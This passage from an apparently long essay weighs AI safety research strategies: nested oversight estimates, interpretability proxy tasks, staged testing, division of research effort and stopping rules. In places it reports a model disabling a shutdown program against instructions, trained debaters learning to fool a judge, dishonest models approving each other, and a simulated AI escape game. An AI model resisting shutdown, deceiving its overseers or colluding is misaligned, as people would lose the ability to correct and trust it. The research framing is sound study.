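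Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If a single large step has a 20% chance of success and two smaller steps have a 60% chance each, the two smaller steps are better because their combined chance is 36%. They used this calculation to find the number of steps with the best overall chance.

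For a gap of 400 points in general Elo between the first guard and the final system, the estimated chances of success were:

- 51.7% for debate;
- 13.5% for Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer;
- 10.0% for finding the malicious change in a program;
- 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from the company that built it.

A result of 51.7% in debate means the judge would do barely better than chance, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates. A guard who acts at random almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher score doesn't show that it is the best of the four methods.

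Like any projected crossover, the estimates also depend on slopes measured over a short range. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so no experiment included a gap of 400. To estimate results at that gap, Engels and colleagues assumed that the lines stay straight, although their own theory includes levelling off. If judges reach a limit before debaters do, the estimates are too optimistic.

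The most doubtful assumption for debate is that stronger debaters will still be no better at misleading a judge. If the debaters' rating rose by 100 points over the whole gap, a judge's chance of success in a single step would fall from 51.7% to about 38%. The debaters in this study were ordinary models following a prompt. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, models that trained against a judge quickly found ways to fool it. A line fitted to untrained debaters may therefore be a poor guide to how trained debaters would perform, even if their general ability is the same.

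The method also assumes that the steps are independent and that any model passing one step is safe to use as the next guard. If a dishonest model got through, it might deliberately approve other dishonest models, so a single failure could undermine every later step. The evaluation used only 20 questions from each of the four question sets, and on one set the judges' ratings hardly rose with general ability.

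Most of these problems have practical solutions. Researchers could train a series of increasingly capable debaters against one fixed judge, then do the same with open consultancy at the same learning rate. Both would use problems with known answers that the judge can't solve alone. If debate scales as its advocates expect, its lead over consultancy should grow as the debaters improve. A shrinking lead would be direct evidence against the claim that debate improves faster than its baseline.

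## Deciding how much more work a losing method deserves

Training a series of debaters against one fixed judge would take a team months, which it could instead spend improving a simpler method. The fourth premise of the argument for continuing is that improving the simpler method would do less good. Interpretability researchers argued publicly about that premise in December 2025, after the retreat from sparse autoencoders.

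### Starting with simple methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but it now recommends a more pragmatic approach. Researchers first choose an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, called a North Star, and then find a proxy task to measure progress towards it. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, the proxy task could be an auditing game like Anthropic's. A proxy task is suitable if success on it would make the researchers more confident that they were getting closer to the goal.

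The team's main evidence is its own work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what a lower error would let anyone do. The team thinks that it learned far more from practical tasks, and that without them it could not have confidently decided to cut back its autoencoder work.

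It also recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing a new one only when they have failed. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that the computer would shut it down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when the instructions asked it not to. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations. (Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models still resisted occasionally.)

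Researchers can explore without a proxy task for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, though slow experiments may need longer. They should then look for a task that confirms what they have found, and they may extend the time once if they find none. The task can be as modest as correctly predicting what a model will do, but it should not depend on the method's own concepts. For example, researchers who label a feature as awareness of being tested have only weak evidence until they show that steering against that awareness changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

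In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a similar standard for all of interpretability. They would judge it by the decisions it makes possible, and their checklist includes whether a method beats prompting and finetuning. But they also defend exploratory work. In 2021, for example, researchers described some transformer layers as a memory that looks up stored information. The description had no specific use at the time, but it led others to methods for editing the facts a model has learned. A strict deadline for a practical result might have ended that work too early.

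### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal that the DeepMind team gave up. He compares current methods to debugging a program with print statements. Each printed value gives a small clue, and the programmer may form a completely wrong picture from these clues. A debugger shows the program's inner state directly and often reveals several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding a model's mechanisms to help most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a scheming model behaves just like one that is not scheming.

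He also argues that knowledge should carry over to future systems, which will probably look very different from current ones. Suppose a lie detector scores 99%, but works only because today's models plan their lies in written reasoning. Someone who knows this can predict that the detector will fail on a model that plans without writing anything down, rather than finding out when it fails, as they would if they knew only the score.

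Gao argues that researchers can measure progress in ambitious work. To test explanations of a model's features, they can use the explanations to predict activations, substitute the predictions for the real activations, and measure how much worse the model performs. To test a circuit, they can disturb everything that should be irrelevant if the circuit is correct and check that the behaviour persists. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to work up to the strict ones.

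As evidence of progress, Gao compares a circuit published in 2022 with circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models. The older circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The newer ones explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI trained new models to be interpretable instead of explaining existing ones. It became less convincing in 2026, when Drori showed that the procedure for finding small circuits could produce one for a nonsense task.

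A method's own measure deserves weight if past improvements on it have come with improvements on something else that people care about. Reconstruction error did not meet this standard for sparse autoencoders, and small circuits also turned out to mean less than researchers had hoped. Gao's stricter tests might meet it, but he admits that researchers have little incentive to use them, because a more rigorous result looks no more impressive than an older, looser one.

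One commenter on Gao's essay objected that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. If the aim is only to understand models better than simpler methods allow, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible reward justifies the bet.

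The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The same commenter wanted ambitious work to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems. The DeepMind team can't rule out that ambitious work will succeed and calls it one bet among several. It claims that the next person to join the field would probably do more good working on proxy tasks with modern models, which could be true even if some people should keep doing what Gao recommends.

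### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He argued that asking how a project will have an impact, and whether it will do so within ten years, steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had invented it.

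Rohin Shah replied that many people think incremental work can reduce the risks from AI substantially, even if no one understands intelligence from first principles. He thought the vast majority of progress happens this way. Ngo worried that engineering without a deep theory helps only if people get lucky, and can easily do harm, though he did not think everyone would die without such a theory. Shah accepted that any particular project might backfire but expected such work as a whole to reduce the risk.

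Shah also argued that if the outcome is still uncertain, many different things should be able to improve the odds, including ordinary engineering. This is persuasive unless people can't tell improvements from mistakes, which he mentioned as a possibility but thought unlikely. The same problem makes losing methods hard to judge. Researchers could improve methods by trial and error if they had reliable tests of safety, but otherwise they may only make the methods look better.

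Newton's success is poor evidence of how often curiosity leads to valuable work, because of survivorship bias. Still, Ngo is probably right that some valuable work would fail any test of its expected impact at the start. This is a better argument for pursuing new ideas than for continuing with methods that have already lost. Advocates of sparse autoencoders, for example, had predicted that classifiers built on them would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but by 2025 that prediction had mostly failed.

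Exploration has worked well for Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic. Its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, they spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that represented the model's character as an assistant. They thought of practical uses for it, such as resisting jailbreaks, only after they had found it. The DeepMind team attributes this success to good judgement and early access to new models, where a lot remains undiscovered, and doubts that most researchers can rely on either. Many groups have already studied sparse autoencoders for years, so another month of exploring them is less likely to turn up something new.

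### When a proxy task stops tracking its goal

The DeepMind team had acknowledged that a proxy task becomes less informative as people optimise for it, and critics in 2026 pressed this weakness. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could mislead them. The critics called this a good habit but replied that it doesn't tell anyone when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. Some also feared that judging interpretability by task scores would leave only the projects that raised a score, whether or not anyone had learned how the model worked.

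The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 show how a proxy could stop tracking its goal. If the researchers had searched for the steering direction that produced the most misbehaviour, they might have found one that made the model behave badly directly, rather than by suppressing its awareness of being tested. They had to choose the direction by how well it suppressed that awareness, and use the rate of misbehaviour only to measure the result.

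A team can detect some drift by holding out a task from development. Suppose it improves a lie detector on five kinds of lie and keeps a sixth for an occasional check. If accuracy on the five rises from 60% to 85% while the sixth stays at 60%, the detector has probably learned something peculiar to the five. If accuracy on the sixth rises to 75%, part of the improvement carries over. A held-out task makes a proxy more trustworthy, but the proxy still isn't safe to rely on, because the check can't reveal a difference between all current models and future ones.

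### Testing before switching

Suppose a team can spend a year either on the baseline, which is sure to produce one unit of improvement, or on a new method, which has a 5% chance of producing ten units and otherwise produces nothing. The new method produces 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units on average, so the team should work on the baseline if those are its only choices.

Now suppose the team can first run a small test, at a cost of 0.1 units. The test passes 80% of the methods that would eventually win and 20% of those that would not. If the team switches to the new method only after a pass, its expected result is

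0.4 + 0.77 − 0.1 = 1.07 units.

To see where each term comes from, imagine 100 teams in this position.

- Five of them have a method that would win, and four of those methods pass. They produce 4 × 10 = 40 units, or 0.4 per team.
- The other 95 have a method that would not win, and 19 of those pass. Their teams switch and produce nothing.
- The remaining 77 methods fail the test, so their teams work on the baseline and produce 77 units, or 0.77 per team.
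- All 100 teams pay for the test, which costs 10 units in total, or 0.1 per team.

Even after a pass, the new method has only a 4 in 23 chance of winning, or about 17%, the same as in the earlier example of a sign of promise. It is still worth pursuing because a 17% chance of ten units gives 1.7 units on average, more than the one unit the baseline would give.

A weaker test can be worse than none. If it passes 60% of eventual winners and 40% of losers, a method that passes has only about a 7% chance of winning. Switching to that method is worth 0.7 units, less than the baseline. The team should therefore stay with the baseline whatever the result, so it has no reason to run the test. If the team runs it anyway and switches after a pass, its expected result falls to 0.79.

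| Plan | Expected units |
|---|---|
| Work on the baseline | 1.00 |
| Work on the new method | 0.50 |
| Run the good test and switch only after a pass | 1.07 |
| Run the weak test and switch only after a pass | 0.79 |
| Run either test and work on the new method whatever the result | 0.40 |

When winners are rare, a test's ability to reject losers matters most. A strict test that passes 60% of winners and 5% of losers would give 1.12 units, more than the original test, although it misses twice as many winners. Researchers who design a test for their own method tend to worry about rejecting it unfairly, so they may well make the test too easy.

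The advantage of 0.07 units is small, and it disappears if the new method's chance of winning is 4% instead of 5%. No team could know its own chance that precisely, because nobody knows how often losing methods recover. A test that uses fewer resources makes the decision less sensitive to this estimate. If the test uses 0.02 units, it is worthwhile for any method with more than about a 3% chance of winning. This is a good argument for the DeepMind team's short trials, provided that a few weeks are enough to tell winners from losers.

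The last row of the table describes a team that runs the test, fails it, makes an excuse and carries on. This team does worse than one that never runs the test, because it spends resources on a result it doesn't use.

### Why a field should divide its effort

The discussion so far has been about one team's choice between methods. A whole field may do better by working on both methods, even when everyone agrees on which is more likely to succeed.

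Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Each chemist would have a better chance with X-rays, so they all choose them, and they still haven't found the structure.

Kitcher supposes that n people working on a method have a probability p(1 − e^(−kn)) of success. Here p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and k determines how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before. If N people are available and the two methods can't both succeed, the best number to put on the more promising method is

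n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

as long as this is less than N. Otherwise everyone should work on the more promising one.

For example, suppose a field has 20 researchers, k is 0.1, and the two methods have intrinsic chances of 60% and 20%. If all 20 work on the first method, the chance of success is 51.9%. The twentieth person adds only 0.9 percentage points, while the first person to switch to the second method would add 1.9. The best split is about 15 on the first method and five on the second, which raises the chance of success to 54.5%. All 20 may still believe that the first method is the better bet, but the five on the second are helping because the others have chosen the first.

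The same formula shows when nobody should work on a method. If the second method's chance were 5% instead of 20%, all 20 people should work on the first, and the field would need at least 26 people before anyone should move to the second. Small fields therefore have less reason to divide their effort than large ones.

The answer also depends on how a method's progress changes as more people work on it. Kitcher considers methods that advance slowly until enough people are working on them, then speed up, and finally level off. One or two people on such a method achieve very little. With two such methods, the field should staff both if each needs less than half of its people to reach full potential, but it should put everyone on the better one if that method could make use of them all. A very small team working on sparse models, for instance, might be a worse use of people than either a large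 enough team or none.

Kitcher gives the example of Alexander du Toit, who kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. He also discusses Joseph Priestley, who defended the phlogiston theory of burning after nearly every other chemist had abandoned it. Du Toit was right and Priestley was wrong, but Kitcher thinks both were useful to their fields, because a few people gave an unpopular theory every chance.

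Kitcher's formula ignores that two safety methods can both succeed, in which case the second helps only as far as it catches what the first misses. Kitcher says that allowing for this makes the algebra longer but leads to similar conclusions. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon make a more serious criticism, which the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes. They found that slightly weakening two of the model's assumptions made it behave quite differently. They conclude that such models can't show that scientists competing to be first will divide themselves among methods in the best way. The basic reason for dividing effort, that the twentieth person on a method usually adds less than the first, does not depend on that claim. But a field can't assume that the right division will arise without anyone arranging it.

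Kevin Zollman studied how a field can abandon a good method by accident. In his models, scientists repeatedly choose whichever option looks better based on their own results and those of their contacts. If the better option does badly by chance in early trials, everyone may drop it, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Something similar may have happened with stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and it did not recover until the 1980s.

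Zollman (2007) found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, because an early disappointing result then doesn't discourage everyone at once. But more reliable communities also took longer to reach the right answer. Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) concludes that disagreement should last long enough to stop people discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that they never settle on one. Limiting information or starting with people who hold extreme opinions can preserve disagreement, but doing both makes it last too long and gives worse results than either alone.

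Interpretability groups already differ somewhat in their approaches. OpenAI has published work on sparse models, while Google DeepMind has moved towards proxy tasks. If most groups leave a method at the same time, after the same few negative results, a funder has some reason to pay one capable group to keep working on it. That reason is weaker for sparse autoencoders, which several independent groups have already tested, than for a neglected method.

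### How deadlines change the decision

A field under time pressure has less time to wait for a losing method to improve. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts AI progress. The group expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

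Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. They calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR's central estimate was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR described the share due to AI, about 80%, as a guess.

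These forecasts have changed quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their dates had hardly changed, but they shortened them sharply less than three months later. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes others who have shortened their forecasts, including Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems might take over within six to 12 months. It also notes that there are many sceptics. Researchers therefore have to plan for a range of dates, which now includes some very early ones.

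An early deadline counts against a method that needs scale to catch up. In the worked example of scaling trends, the new method would overtake the baseline after about six years if compute grew 4.1-fold a year. After one year, its error would be 26% and the baseline's 19%. A company choosing an oversight method then should use the baseline, even though the new method is improving faster.

Deadlines can also reverse the staged decision. Suppose the new method's ten units are worth nothing after the deadline, while the baseline's one unit arrives in time. Running the good test is then worthwhile only if a winning method has at least an 83% chance of being ready by the deadline. At 80%, running the test first gives an expected 0.99 units, slightly less than the one unit from working on the baseline from the start.

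The DeepMind team gave special weight to work that would produce useful results within two to five years. But a commenter on Gao's essay would call research promising if it could do so with ten years of effort, "plus maybe lots of AI labour". If AI systems do most of the research, that work might take far less than ten years.

However, the same AI labour speeds up work on the systems that need oversight. Suppose a safety method needs ten more years of work at today's pace, and the dangerous system is three years away. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, the method will take two years and the system about seven months, so the method will still be too late. It would arrive in time only if AI sped up the safety work more than three times as much as it sped up work on the system.

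AI may speed up some kinds of safety work more than others. AI systems that do research can write fast software, search for good settings and repeat comparisons, so they could quickly remove whatever part of a method's disadvantage exists because the method is less developed. They can do less about a method that needs a thousand times as much compute, because new chips and power stations take years to build. They should also make faster progress where they can check their own results. METR's measure consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers, so it is little evidence of how much AI will speed up research that depends on judgement.

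A team that expects help from AI can prepare now by building good tests, datasets and tools. Even if the method later fails, others can use the same tests on its rivals. But the AI that helps might be misaligned. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If such a system worked on a method meant to detect misaligned AI, people would need some other way to check the work. Amodei has said he hopes interpretability will succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful, and methods that need powerful models to finish them don't fit that plan well.

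### Agreeing in advance when to stop

Deciding in stages helps only if the team will act on a bad result, and that is hard after years of work on a method. Before starting, the team should write down what it predicts, when it will check, and what result would end the project. A team working on debate might agree on the following plan (the figures are invented).

1. **Prediction:** When the debaters are replaced with the next generation of models, debate's lead over open consultancy will grow from three percentage points to seven. The reason is that stronger critics will find more flaws that the judge can check.
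2. **Conditions:** The judge stays the same, and the problems have known answers that it can't work out alone. Someone who prefers consultancy tunes the baseline, with the same computing budget.
3. **Date and budget:** Four people will work on the project until 1 June 2027.
4. **Result that ends the work:** The lead grows by less than two points.
5. **Result that earns more support:** The lead grows by at least two points, and debate also does better on a set of problems that the team has kept back.
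6. **Decision:** A researcher from outside the project compares the results with the plan and publishes both.

The stopping rule has to allow for chance. If each method is about 75% accurate and the team uses 10,000 problems for each of the four measurements, chance will typically move the measured growth by about 0.9 points. If the true growth is four points, the measured growth will fall below two points only about 1% of the time. With 500 problems, chance would typically move it by almost four points, and the team would often end a good project or continue a bad one. Differences between training runs add uncertainty, so the team should repeat the runs before it sets the threshold.

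The reason for the prediction matters as well as the number. If the lead grows but the judge rarely checks the critic's claims, the team predicted the growth for the wrong reason and should be less confident that it will continue.

An unclear result is tempting to reinterpret. The team can use the DeepMind rule and allow one extension, with a new date and a named problem to fix, such as a software fault that ruined half the runs. It should not change the task or the threshold after seeing the scores. If someone then asks Feyerabend's question, why not wait a little longer, the team can reply that it chose the date before it knew which answer it would want.

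A two-point lead on a practical task within a year may be the wrong goal for ambitious work. The plan can use one of Gao's measures instead, as long as the team also names something outside the method that the measure should predict. For instance, the team could predict that a circuit will pass a stricter test than any earlier circuit has, and that people who study the circuit will foresee a mistake the model makes on new inputs. If the circuit passes but nobody can predict the model's behaviour any better, the team has raised its score without understanding the model better.

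A team can end a project without abandoning the idea. It can publish its code, data and negative results, and state what would justify another attempt. For debate, this might be a judge that checks critics' claims much more reliably, and for sparse models, a chip that handles scattered weights well. Someone can then watch for that change with little effort while the rest of the team works on something else.
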